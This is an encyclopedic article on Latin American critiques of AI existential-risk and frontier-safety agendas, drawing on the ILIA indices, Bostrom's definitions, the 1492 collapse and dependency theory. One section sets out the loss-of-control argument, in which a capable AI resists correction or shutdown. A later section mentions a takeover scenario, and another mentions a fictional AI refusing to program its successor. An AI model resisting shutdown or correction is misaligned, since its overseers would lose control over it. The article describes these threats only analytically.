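# Latin American critiques of existential-risk and frontier-safety agendas

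## Existential risk, frontier safety and Latin America's place in AI

Since 2023 many AI researchers, company heads and charities, most of them in North America and Europe, have warned that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Governments and companies have set up institutions to address that risk. Some Latin American scholars, journalists, activists and officials argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes in the region, for example through facial recognition in policing. Others accept that the danger may be real but object to who defines it and who decides what to do about it. A smaller group works on the danger itself. These positions draw on older Latin American thought about dependence on foreign technology, but they respond to ideas and institutions from the field of AI safety.

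### The basic terms

An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second half of the definition includes outcomes that need not kill anyone, such as a worldwide dictatorship that no later generation could overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or the collapse of institutions, that need not be permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would probably recover. Writers on all sides use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters because a person can doubt that AI will cause human extinction and still think it quite likely that AI will help somebody make a biological weapon.

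Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. GPT-4 was frontier AI when the American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Frontier safety is the research, testing and rules meant to prevent severe harm from such models. Part of this work concerns misuse, where a person uses a model to attack a computer network or design a pathogen. The rest concerns loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down advanced AI systems.

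Most of the argument for existential risk rests on loss of control, and it runs roughly as follows. Developers train a model, largely by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they wanted. A system that pursues almost any goal over a long period will do better at it if nobody switches it off or alters it, so a capable system may resist correction even though nobody designed it to. That resistance could succeed if such systems also outperform people at planning, persuasion and computer intrusion, and if companies and governments have by then let them run much of the economy. Each of these steps can be disputed, but much of the Latin American criticism instead concerns the importance people attach to the argument, or the interests of the people who make it.

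### The two texts of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published the pause letter in March 2023, dated 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not agree to it quickly. Developers and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols.

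The letter listed propaganda and the automation of jobs as dangers, as well as non-human minds that might replace humanity. Its proposals included regulators, liability for harm and ways to mark AI-generated content. Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, but no leading laboratory paused.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence of 22 words. The signatories declared that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, as with other large-scale dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, date or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. Bengio signed again, along with his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sympathetic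 readers thought the people building AI were sincere in signing a warning about it, while hostile readers thought they were advertising it. Both views appeared in the Latin American press.

### The institutions of frontier safety

Three kinds of institution have developed around these concerns. The first was the company safety framework, a document in which a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous, describes how it will test for them, and sets out the safeguards it will require before releasing a model that has them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by May 2024. The company writes the framework, judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and can revise the text. Outsiders have little control over any of this unless a law gives it to them.

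AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise government on their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes. The founding members included Kenya but no Latin American country.

The third institution is a series of summits. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The official titles partly reflect how the agenda widened, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. Latin American governments have taken part and signed some of the resulting texts.

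### What the region builds and what it uses

As of December 2026, American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the frontier models. Chinese companies build the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No Latin American organisation trains models at either level. The region's best-known effort is LatamGPT, an open language model coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). Its developers obtained training data through agreements with the institutions that held it, because many countries lack clear rules on text and data mining. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) reported that this has limited the model's scale.

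The figures that both critics and officials cite most often come from an annual index that CENIA produces with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán et al., 2026) compared 19 countries on more than a hundred sub-indicators. The European Union paid for the work, and Google and Amazon Web Services supported it. The region has 8.8% of the world's population and 6.6% of its economic output but received 1.12% of global AI investment.

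Soto and colleagues put the shortfall at a factor of six in one place and seven in another, while the head of ECLAC, in his foreword, cites a separate study that found a factor of four. Dividing 6.6 by 1.12 gives 5.9, so six is the right multiple for these figures. A few very large American funding rounds probably make up much of the global total, and many other regions would look small beside them too.

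Computing power is scarce and unevenly spread. Soto and colleagues report that Brazil has more than 121,000 teraflops of high-performance computing (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second), compared with 8,582 for Argentina and 7,235 for Mexico. They put Brazil's share at over 90% of the regional total, but it is about 88% of the total for these three countries alone. El Capitan, a single US government supercomputer, ran at about 1.7 million teraflops when it entered service in 2024, more than twelve times the three countries' combined capacity. More than half of the 19 countries have no high-performance infrastructure at all.

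Most Latin American countries also lose more AI specialists to emigration than they gain, according to Soto and colleagues' analysis of LinkedIn profiles. Departures rose sharply in 2022, and losses were heaviest in Argentina and Venezuela. AI engineers' share of the region's workforce is growing, but the world average is growing more than twice as fast. Brazil and Mexico have 68% of the region's active AI researchers, and only seven countries in the region have had papers in the main tracks of the top international conferences.

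Latin Americans are heavy users of AI. According to ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025), a short online summary of the index, the region accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, more than its share of internet users, and ranks third among world regions in downloads of generative AI applications. Latin Americans also help produce AI and bear some of the harms of its production. Globethics' *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026), a joint position of 30 civil society and academic organisations, points to data labellers and content moderators who often work without labour protection or psychological support, and to data centres that draw cooling water in places already short of it.

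The 2026 edition of the index, which ECLAC and CENIA presented on 20 October, covers 20 countries and shows a similar pattern. Chile leads with 71.4 points out of 100, ahead of Brazil and Uruguay, but Corvalán (2026) reported in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* that it trails the European and Asian comparison countries in infrastructure, research and adoption. Brazil now has 92% of the region's processing capacity. TeleSemana reported that Germany's capacity is 29 times larger, but did not make clear whether it meant larger than Brazil's or the whole region's, which are nearly the same. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget to carry theirs out, as El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also noted. Only 6.8% of small firms use AI.

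ECLAC interprets these numbers in economic terms. At the launch, its executive secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, argued that taking part in the AI revolution is not enough, and that the region has to become better at creating, capturing and distributing the value AI generates (Belaich, 2026, *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran la región en inteligencia artificial*).

### Four claims in one critique

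"The Latin American critique" of existential-risk and frontier-safety agendas usually contains four claims. Each needs different evidence, and a person can hold any of them without the rest.

One critique is that catastrophe is the wrong priority. Critics can accept that extinction is possible and still argue this, on the grounds that present harms are certain and serious, future ones are speculative, and money and legislative time are limited. They often add the displacement claim, which is that attention to catastrophic AI risk takes attention, money or legislation away from present harms. This claim could be wrong even if present harms should come first, since public concern about both kinds of harm might grow together. Only evidence about budgets, news coverage and laws can settle whether it is true.

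Critics also object that the warnings come from a small circle of companies, universities and philanthropic funders, mostly in the United States and Britain. A small, unrepresentative group can be right, but a thousand signatures from people who have read the same books and work for the same few employers are weaker evidence than a thousand from people who reached the conclusion separately. Such a group may also overlook dangers its members never encounter, such as a safety filter that works in English but fails in Guaraní.

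A more political claim is that the agenda serves firms and states in the Global North. In the stronger version, companies deliberately promote fear to win prestige or keep out competitors. The weaker version concerns only effects. If testing and licensing rules are expensive, large companies can afford them and a university in Córdoba cannot, whatever legislators intended. The weaker version is easier to defend. The pause letter counts against the stronger one, because its signatories asked the leading firms to stop work and the firms declined. The extinction statement fits the stronger version better, since three chief executives signed it and it made no demands. The claim has to be argued measure by measure, because a rule on incident reporting and a restriction on chip exports do not benefit the same people.

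A final complaint is that Latin America has little say in how AI is governed. The organisations in the Globethics document put this to the United Nations before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, writing that the region has "historically occupied a peripheral place" in the forums that set the rules of the digital economy. They say that few Latin Americans sit on the main bodies that write technical standards, that the work demands continuous attendance, and that the documents exist almost exclusively in English. They ask for public money to pay for sustained representation, shared computing infrastructure and an independent capacity to audit AI systems. Latin American governments have attended the AI summits, but the complaint is hard to dispute because the region has so small a part in building the models. It is also compatible with fear of catastrophe, since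 people who think a company in California might cause human extinction have good reason to want a vote on what it does.

Latin American views on these questions differ. The 30 organisations want binding international instruments and prohibitions without exceptions. Álvaro Soto and Rodrigo Durán of CENIA, by contrast, complain in their preface to the 2025 index that Latin American governments often put regulatory debates first, at the risk of holding back useful technology. ECLAC's officials worry mainly that the region will get too little out of AI. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) reported that the aim at their ministerial conference in December 2026 was for the region to stop merely using AI and start keeping some of the value. Jornal de Brasília's *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA* (2026) reported ECLAC's warning the same week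 that Latin America was missing its chance to use AI to escape low productivity.

These camps also overlap. The people Soto and colleagues thank for their help include Beatriz Busaniche, president of the Argentine digital-rights foundation Vía Libre, and Carlos Gutiérrez, a senior researcher at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

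## What counts as an existential risk

Part of the dispute over AI and existential risk is about the word "existential". In the technical sense it concerns the fate of humanity as a whole, but in everyday speech people also call a threat existential when it could destroy a town, a language or a way of life. A claim that makes sense in everyday speech can seem absurd to a reader who knows only the technical sense. Latin American history includes an event that was existential in the everyday sense but not in the technical one.

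### The collapse after 1492

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it. A terminal harm kills them, or does permanent damage that leaves them far less able to live as they would wish. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and a fatal car crash is a personal, terminal one. Bostrom defined existential risks as those that are both global and terminal.

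After Europeans reached the Americas in 1492, most of the people living there died, many from diseases new to the continent. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined several methods of estimating the earlier population and calculated that 56 million people had died by 1600. YES! Magazine's *How Colonization of the Americas Killed 90 Percent of Their Indigenous People* (2019) gives a death rate above 90% and puts the original population at a tenth of the world's. Together these figures imply about 60 million inhabitants before contact. According to Koch and colleagues, forest regrowth on former farmland absorbed 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon and helped lower atmospheric carbon dioxide around 1610. The deaths were the largest mortality event in human history as a share of the people then alive, according to The World's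 *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population*.

The conquest of the Americas was not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. Humanity survived, and its overall potential did not shrink permanently, since world population recovered and kept growing. Bostrom classes such events as local, terminal risks. His example is a genocide that annihilates a people, and he notes that "this happened to several Indian nations". "Local" poorly describes an event that spanned two continents, but his grid has no category between local and global.

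This does not make the collapse a minor matter. Bostrom warns that even an endurable global disaster may be extremely horrible. But he also writes that the worst disasters people have lived through, including smallpox and both world wars, are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" for humankind as a whole, and that they have not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness. That is hard to accept of an event that killed about one person in ten.

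The definition also affects priorities. Bostrom singles out existential disasters because they would alter the course of civilisation "for all time to come". Anyone who gives great weight to future generations may therefore rank a small chance of extinction above a much larger chance of a catastrophe like the one that began in 1492, confined to a single continent. People on that continent can accept all the facts and still object to the ranking. The conflict is less sharp in practice, because frontier safety also covers catastrophic risks. For example, a laboratory that tests whether a model can help somebody design a pathogen does the same work whether the pathogen would kill everyone on one continent or everyone on Earth.

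The part of the definition about lost potential is less neutral than it sounds. Bostrom's existential disasters include what he calls crunches, in which human life continues but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into "posthumanity". A peaceful world that could never become posthuman would therefore count as an existential disaster, while the death of nine in ten people in the Americas would not. Philosophers in the field also dispute the concept. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether it should cover the human species or intelligent and sentient life more broadly, and whether it matters if that life stays on Earth. These revisions enlarge the group whose survival matters, whereas the objection based on 1492 concerns groups much smaller than the species.

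### Worlds that have already ended

The Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro made that objection in *Há mundo por vir?* (2014), a book about climate change published in English as *The Ends of the World* (2016). They write that for the native peoples of the Americas the world ended five centuries ago, and they date the first sign of that end to 12 October 1492. They put the losses at up to 95% of the native population over a century and a half, which some demographers estimate was a fifth of the world's people. More recent accounts give half that share, and Danowski and Viveiros de Castro acknowledge that the scale is still hotly disputed.

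Danowski and Viveiros de Castro use "world" to mean more than a population. They argue that the invaders saw the Americas as a world without people, partly because so many had died and partly because Europeans did not regard the rest as fully human. In their account, the survivors became people without a world, comparable to castaways, refugees and precarious tenants. They call the end of the world a "fractal" event, one that recurs at different scales. Their present-day examples include the murder of Indigenous leaders in the Amazon and the eviction of peasant families to enlarge a soya field.

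In *Ideias para adiar o fim do mundo*, translated as *Ideas to Postpone the End of the World*, Krenak (2019), an Indigenous leader and writer from south-eastern Brazil, reaches a similar view from the history of contagion. He describes the European who stepped onto a tropical beach as a walking plague who did not know he was one. For the peoples who met him and died, the world ended in the sixteenth century. Krenak adds that he is not excusing the conquest. He also discusses a more recent disaster. In November 2015 a dam belonging to the mining company Samarco burst, and about 45 million cubic metres of iron-mining waste covered the river Doce, which the Krenak people call Watu and regard as their grandfather. The disaster left them, he says, in the condition of "a world that ended".

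Krenak also doubts that there is a single humanity whose potential anyone could measure. He describes humanity as a club that has long treated Indigenous peoples, coastal fishing communities and the descendants of escaped slaves as a "sub-humanity". If he is right, people who speak of humanity's potential may be thinking only of the club's members.

In both books, a people's world consists of its land, language, kin and ways of living, and it can be lost even if some of the people survive. Many peoples lost all of this after 1492, so on this view their world has already ended. The history is sound, but Bostrom could accept this argument and still call the event local and terminal rather than existential, because his definition of existential risk concerns humanity as a whole.

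Danowski and Viveiros de Castro conclude that the Maya can teach others how to live after the end of the world. The Maya lived through the collapse of their cities between the seventh and tenth centuries and then through the conquest, yet their population is now growing and their language flourishes. Human extinction differs from these catastrophes because it would leave no survivors to learn from.

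They pose a stronger challenge when they write about Europe, arguing that without the plunder of the Americas there would have been no capitalism and later no industrial revolution. Historians disagree about how much colonial wealth contributed, but if it contributed a lot, the conquest did change humanity's long-term course, contrary to Bostrom's remark about ripples. It would still not count as existential, because it did not reduce humanity's total potential. Someone who measured only that total might even have to count the conquest as a gain, which is a good reason not to judge the severity of disasters by it alone.

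None of the three authors uses the past to dismiss future danger. Krenak suspects that people preach the end of the world to make others give up their dreams, but he also writes that the threat his people once faced now faces everyone. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro expect ecological collapse to hit the poorest first and eventually reach everyone. They also say that some technical choices, most plainly nuclear weapons, could drive the species extinct with no chance to begin again.

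AI is marginal to both books. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro mention it in a brief, ironic passage about the dreams of "Singularitarians", who expect machine intelligence to transform humanity. In the passage, they imagine machines clever enough to resist human stupidity, and quote the American novelist David Brin on an artificial mind that proves its intelligence by refusing to program its successor. It is unclear whether anyone has since applied either book to AI at length. Two critiques of AI with similar arguments, the AI Now Institute's lexicon entry and the Latinoamérica21 article discussed below, cite neither book. One possible parallel is that Krenak's unwitting plague carrier and the argument about loss of control both involve a disaster that nobody intends.

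### Changing the concept or changing the route

Singh and Vale proposed the more radical revision in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, published in October 2021 in *A New AI Lexicon*, a series from the AI Now Institute, an American research institute. They were doctoral candidates at Edinburgh and Leiden, and their examples come mostly from Africa, the Middle East and Asia. They start from the idea that whether a risk is existential depends on a society's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the threat itself. Since societies in the Global South are often more exposed and less protected, a hazard that a rich country could absorb may be existential for a poor one.

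The history after 1492 supports this premise better than any example in the essay. Smallpox was familiar in Europe, and European societies survived it. In the Americas, where nobody had immunity, it helped destroy whole peoples. The effect of the same virus depended largely on who was exposed to it and under what conditions.

Singh and Vale go further and say that AI already exposes Southern populations to risks equal in magnitude and moral significance to those in the existential-risk literature. They point to autonomous weapons in Libya, to chatbots that could replace call-centre workers in the Philippines, and to mining and electronic waste. People have died in some of these cases and could lose their livelihoods in others. But the essay contains no evidence that any of these harms could annihilate a population or permanently cripple it, so the examples don't support the claim of equal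 magnitude.

The critics have a better argument in Bostrom's later category of "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. They say that a future in which some people enjoy superintelligence while the South suffers ecological collapse and widespread misery should count. It would count if the misery were permanent and extensive enough to ruin humanity's future as a whole, but the critics would have to show that it would be permanent.

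Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, keeps the same existential outcome but describes a different way of reaching it. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

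Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has polluted public debate, and criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. For example, people who cannot agree on facts find it harder to respond to an attack, and a government that lacks public trust may turn to more surveillance, which reduces trust further.

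Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and she does not say that surveillance or unemployment is existential in itself. This makes her version easier to defend than Singh and Vale's. It also lets researchers in Latin America who study surveillance or disinformation argue that their work bears on existential risk without exaggerating any single harm. A related idea is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI makes human participation unnecessary.

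Bostrom's 2002 list already included a gradual route, which he called "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation slowly but irrevocably loses what people value. Kasirzadeh adds a connection between existential risk and ordinary harms that ethicists already study. Her scenario is a thought experiment, though, and she gives it no probability. Societies often recover from several crises at once, so a critic can fairly ask what would prevent recovery in her scenario. She leaves it to other work to find the critical thresholds, and without them almost any social harm could pass for a step towards collapse.

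Arguing this way also raises a moral problem. If officials care about a wrongly arrested man only because his case may contribute to the fall of civilisation, they have missed the main reason to help him.

### AI companies as an existential risk

*Biokleptocratic AI companies pose an existential risk*, written by a public-health scholar and an environmental journalist and published by Latinoamérica21 in June 2026, applies the term "existential risk" to the companies themselves. It accuses them of "biokleptocracy", which it defines as a regime based on seizing the natural and human resources that sustain life for the sake of self-serving technological advancement. The resources it lists are water, land, minerals and books. According to the article, a single data centre can use as much water as 360,000 homes. It also cites a United Nations University report that the data centres behind AI used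 as much electricity in the previous year as Argentina, Chile and Colombia combined.

The most useful material concerns Brazil and Chile. Both have data centres in places hotter than 27 °C, the upper limit that industry standards recommend, and cooling them takes extra power and water in countries already short of water. Solar and wind projects in Brazil have caused deforestation and the loss of farmland, so a company can cut its emissions by using renewable energy while people near those projects lose land.

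These are serious grievances, but the Latinoamérica21 article does not say whose existence is at risk or why the damage would be irreversible. Some of it might be, such as the loss of a species when a forest is destroyed. Other examples do not fit. The article reports that Anthropic may have destroyed up to two million books after scanning them, but a work is not lost if other copies survive. The gravest charge is that software from the American company Palantir enabled genocide in Gaza. That charge would fit in Bostrom's grid, because he uses genocide as an example of a local, terminal harm. But the article gives it one sentence and no source, and it has little to do with extraction.

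### Recoverable for whom?

A defender of the narrow definition will reply that this wider use hides the difference between recoverable and unrecoverable harm. Kasirzadeh reports that researchers usually separate social from existential risks partly on this ground. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, as Bostrom points out, but nobody can learn that way from extinction. A government can revoke a data centre's water permit or make its owner pay compensation, but after a terminal disaster there may be no government and nobody to compensate. Such a disaster has to be prevented, which is why frontier safety relies so heavily on testing models before release. The two kinds of harm therefore need different remedies, such as water tariffs for data centres in Chile and pre-release tests for systems that could escape control.

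The reply is right about policy, but it doesn't specify who has to recover. Many of the peoples who met the Europeans after 1492 never recovered, although humanity as a whole did. A minister who calls a harm recoverable should be able to say whether she means recoverable for the country or for the people who live beside the mine. Bostrom's grid allows both answers because it treats scope and intensity separately. A critic can say that AI poses a local, terminal risk to a particular people, and give evidence that the people could disappear or permanently lose its way of life.

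Critics have an understandable reason to prefer the word "existential" to "local terminal risk." Governments have held summits and founded institutes to deal with extreme risks from AI, but not to deal with local terminal risks. Stretching "existential" to cover every serious harm would probably not create such institutions, though. Officials who have heard the word applied to shredded books will find it easier to ignore when an Indigenous community applies it to its own survival.

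## Dependency theory and technological sovereignty

Critics who say that frontier safety serves firms and states in the Global North often draw on dependency theory, sometimes without naming it. This Latin American school attributes underdevelopment to the terms on which poorer economies are tied to richer ones. Its founders asked why countries that exported beef, copper and coffee stayed poorer than countries that exported machines. Several writers now ask the same question about countries that supply data and rent AI.

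### Prebisch on the terms of trade

The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch wrote the school's starting text for ECLAC, the UN commission that now co-produces the regional AI index. The usual argument at the time against building factories in Latin America was that the region did not need them to benefit from industrial progress elsewhere. As British factories became more efficient, competition would lower the price of British goods, and an Argentine rancher could buy more of them with the same amount of beef. In *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, Prebisch (1950) accepted this reasoning but denied that prices had moved that way.

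Prebisch's evidence was the terms of trade, meaning the quantity of imports that a given quantity of exports will buy. In British trade statistics, an index of the quantity of manufactures that a fixed amount of food and raw materials could buy fell from 100 in 1876–80 to 64.1 in 1936–38. Prebisch thought the figure should have risen, because productivity had grown faster in factories than on farms and in mines. Hans Singer, a German-born economist, published a similar argument in the same month, May 1950. *The Origins and Interpretation of the Prebisch-Singer Thesis* (Toye and Toye, 2012) defines the thesis as the claim that primary products have lost value against manufactures over the long run.

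In Prebisch's example, 100 units of farm produce initially buy 100 finished goods. Productivity then rises by 20% on farms and 60% in factories. If incomes stay the same and prices fall with costs, finished goods get cheaper faster than farm produce does, and both sides gain equally. If farm incomes instead rise by 20%, in line with productivity, while factory owners and workers raise theirs by 80%, finished goods become more expensive.

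| | Prices fall with costs | Factory incomes outrun productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Finished goods that 100 units of farm produce buy | 116.7 | 93.3 |
| Finished goods that farmers can buy with their 120 units | 140 | 112 |
| Finished goods that industrial producers can buy | 140 | 168 |

In the right-hand column, farmers are still better off than at the start, but they can buy only 12% more despite becoming 20% more productive. The industrial side can buy 68% more after a 60% rise in productivity. Part of the farmers' productivity gain has gone to the industrial side.

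Prebisch used booms and slumps to explain why raw-material prices fell relative to industrial prices over time. Raw-material prices rise faster than industrial prices in a boom and fall further in a slump. Workers in industrial countries win higher wages in booms and resist cuts in slumps, so firms there save money by paying less for raw materials. Farm and mine workers in Latin America were mostly unorganised and could not resist wage cuts in the same way, so their incomes fell further behind with each cycle.

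Prebisch's statistics left out improvements in the quality of manufactures, as he admitted. The British import prices he used also included shipping, which had become much cheaper, so part of the apparent fall in raw-material prices was a fall in freight costs. Economists with better data have since found a weaker and less regular decline, and Chinese demand reversed it for about a decade after 2000.

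Prebisch's remedy was industrialisation, financed partly by continued exports. He opposed self-sufficiency as an end in itself. He also complained that neighbouring countries were setting up the same industries, each for a market too small to support them. A government planning its own national language model has the same problem of duplicating its neighbours' work for too small a market.

### Marini, Cardoso and Faletto

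By the 1960s Argentina, Brazil and Mexico had plenty of factories, but foreign companies owned many of them. Dependency theorists disagreed about what this meant.

The Brazilian Marxist Ruy Mauro Marini took the bleakest view of dependency. In *Dialéctica de la dependencia*, first published in 1973, Marini (1991) defined it as a relation of subordination between formally independent nations, in which production in the weaker nation changes in ways that keep it subordinate. On this account, dependency can only produce more dependency. Industrial countries sell goods that others cannot easily make, at prices above the value of the labour in them. Employers in the weaker nation lose profit on this exchange and recover it by making people work harder or longer, or by cutting their pay below what they need to stay fit for work. Marini called this super-exploitation, which means paying for labour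 below its value. He thought fairer trade would not end it, and wanted to abolish international trade based on exchange value.

Fernando Henrique Cardoso, the sociologist who later became president of Brazil, thought this kind of pessimism was out of date. In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1972), he pointed out that manufacturing had grown from 7% of American direct investment in the region in 1929 to 34% in 1968. In Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, the share was about two-thirds. General Motors and Volkswagen were building cars in the region to sell there, so they needed local customers who could afford them. Cardoso concluded that a country could be dependent and still develop, although he expected the gap between its modern and backward sectors to widen.

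With the Chilean sociologist Enzo Faletto, Cardoso had also written the school's best-known book, *Dependencia y desarrollo en América Latina*. Ten years later they added a chapter, *Post scriptum a "Dependencia y desarrollo en América Latina"* (Cardoso and Faletto, 1977), in which they argued that the outcome depends heavily on politics inside each country, and above all on the alliances between local business, the state and multinational companies. Chile, Uruguay and Brazil all received foreign aid, but only Brazil boomed.

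Cardoso and Faletto also wrote about who makes international rules. In their account, the post-war trade agreements and the International Monetary Fund operated under American political dominance and helped the United States gain control of the world economy. They saw a turning point in 1963, when the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests and France and China refused to join. France built its own nuclear force so that the two superpowers could not bargain over French territory.

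In *The Consumption of Dependency Theory in the United States* (1977), Cardoso complained that US scholars had turned a series of critical historical studies of dependency into a paradigm for consumption. The same could happen with AI if "dependency" becomes a label for any country that uses ChatGPT.

### Sabato, Varsavsky and technological sovereignty

Jorge Sabato, who ran the metallurgy department of Argentina's atomic energy commission, took up the practical question of what a country should do about imported technology. In a 1968 essay with the political scientist Natalio Botana, he drew a triangle with government, industry and research institutions at its corners. In rich countries, the three deal constantly with one another. In Latin America, their strongest links were often with foreign countries, since factories bought foreign designs and scientists worked on problems that interested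 foreign colleagues. Sabato did not expect Argentina to invent everything, but when it bought its first nuclear power station from Germany, his colleagues studied the purchase component by component to find the parts that Argentine firms could supply.

In *Ciencia, política y cientificismo* (1969), the mathematician Oscar Varsavsky attacked scientists who took their research priorities and standards of quality from foreign journals. He thought a society with different aims would need different science. Prebisch had made a milder complaint in 1950, when he wrote that general economic theory had a "false sense of universality", but he also insisted that Latin American economists had to know foreign theory well.

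The idea of technological sovereignty comes out of dependency theory. It means a country's or region's capacity to decide which technology it builds, buys and permits, and on what terms. A country can import most of its technology and still have considerable sovereignty if its engineers understand the products well enough to bargain over them or turn them down. *Labor-atories of Digital Economies* places Chile's Cybersyn, a computer network for managing state industry under Salvador Allende, and Brazil's free-software movements in a regional tradition of locally rooted technology.

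### Grain and data

In 2023 Luciana Benotti, a specialist in language processing at the National University of Córdoba, applied Prebisch's argument to AI. In *Automatización y dependencia*, Massare (2023) quoted her as saying that Argentina supplies raw data and receives artificial intelligence in almost the same way it exports grain and imports processed food. She added that countries would at some point have to discuss taxing the profits companies make from this raw material.

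Prebisch's numbers can illustrate the comparison. Suppose a country supplies 20% more data, and the company that trains models on it becomes 60% more productive. If the company lowers its prices as its costs fall, the country's data is worth 140 units of AI service instead of 100. If the company's owners and engineers take the gains as income, the data is worth only 112.

The comparison between data and exported raw materials fails in one respect, because data can be copied and is not used up. Wheat shipped from Rosario to Rotterdam is no longer available in Rosario. A hospital that sends its scans to a company in California still has them, and a local university can train a model on the same files, although the country has lost control over who else uses the scans and patients may have lost some privacy.

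Data also usually has no price, because people hand it over when they use a free service. Argentina pays for AI subscriptions with dollars from soya and other exports, so the terms of trade for those exports still matter more to it than any exchange rate between data and AI. The price of using a model as capable as GPT-4 has fallen steeply since 2023, which is how Prebisch thought the periphery should benefit from technical progress. He argued that the prices of manufactures had not fallen in this way. Countries may still spend more in total as they use AI more and move to newer models.

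Benotti is right that the companies that turn data into a product earn the larger share. They sell the product many times over, and the people who supplied the data get none of the proceeds. A tax on those profits would not depend on data being scarce. But explaining why the companies can keep the gains requires looking at what stops others from copying the product.

### Rikap on intellectual monopoly and the cloud

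The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap, of University College London and CONICET, Argentina's national research council, studies the growing concentration of intangible assets, such as patents, data and know-how, and the unequal distribution of the income from them. She calls the companies that hold these assets intellectual monopolies. They draw on knowledge that many universities, start-ups and users help to create, and then control access to the results.

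Some of Rikap's evidence comes from comparing scientific papers with patents. In *The Digital Innovation Race* (2021), she and the Danish economist Bengt-Åke Lundvall found that the largest technology companies write papers with many outside organisations but share ownership of very few patents. This supports her account of how the companies keep the results of joint research. Patents are an imperfect measure for AI, however, since companies protect their best models mainly by keeping them secret. Companies have also given away a lot of research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and rivals in the United States and China built on it.

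Cloud computing adds another form of dependence. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold roughly two-thirds of the world cloud market. A ministry that builds its services on Amazon's tools cannot easily move them elsewhere. Even leading AI developers have trained their models on the clouds of companies that invested in them. Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* describes this as control of the technology ecosystem "beyond ownership". The Oxford Internet Institute's *Who rules the AI age*, the notice for a talk by Rikap, says that only the United States and China deal with these companies on more equal terms.

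Rikap's remedy requires governments to do more than buy computers. In a policy brief on Europe, Rikap (2025) defined digital sovereignty as democratic control over essential technologies, and said this requires the capacity to understand and develop them. Grohmann and Costa Barbosa (2025), in *Sovereignty-as-a-service*, studied official materials from 2022 and 2023 and found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were redefining digital sovereignty through their own cloud programmes. The companies' version is narrower than Rikap's, because a government that buys such a product may gain more control over where its data is stored but still depends on the supplier.

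### AI as a new structural dependency

Phenomenal World's *Technolatinas* (2025) describes Latin American technology companies that have grown quickly while depending on infrastructure owned by Google, Amazon and Alibaba. Musello (2025), in *(Re)reading dependency*, gives the example of Mercado Libre, the region's leading online marketplace, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Musello, who teaches in Quito, reports on a group of researchers who began rereading the dependency theorists that April. They see data labelling as a modern case of Marini's super-exploitation because it connects people in poorer countries to a global industry on terms that keep them poor.

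The group also discussed Taiwan, a formerly peripheral economy that now makes much of the world's advanced hardware. They decided that it had not escaped dependency, because the dominant economies were growing much faster in the same sector. This is hard to accept, since Taiwan has become rich and American AI companies cannot train their models without its chips. If even Taiwan counts as dependent, it is difficult to think of a result that would contradict the theory.

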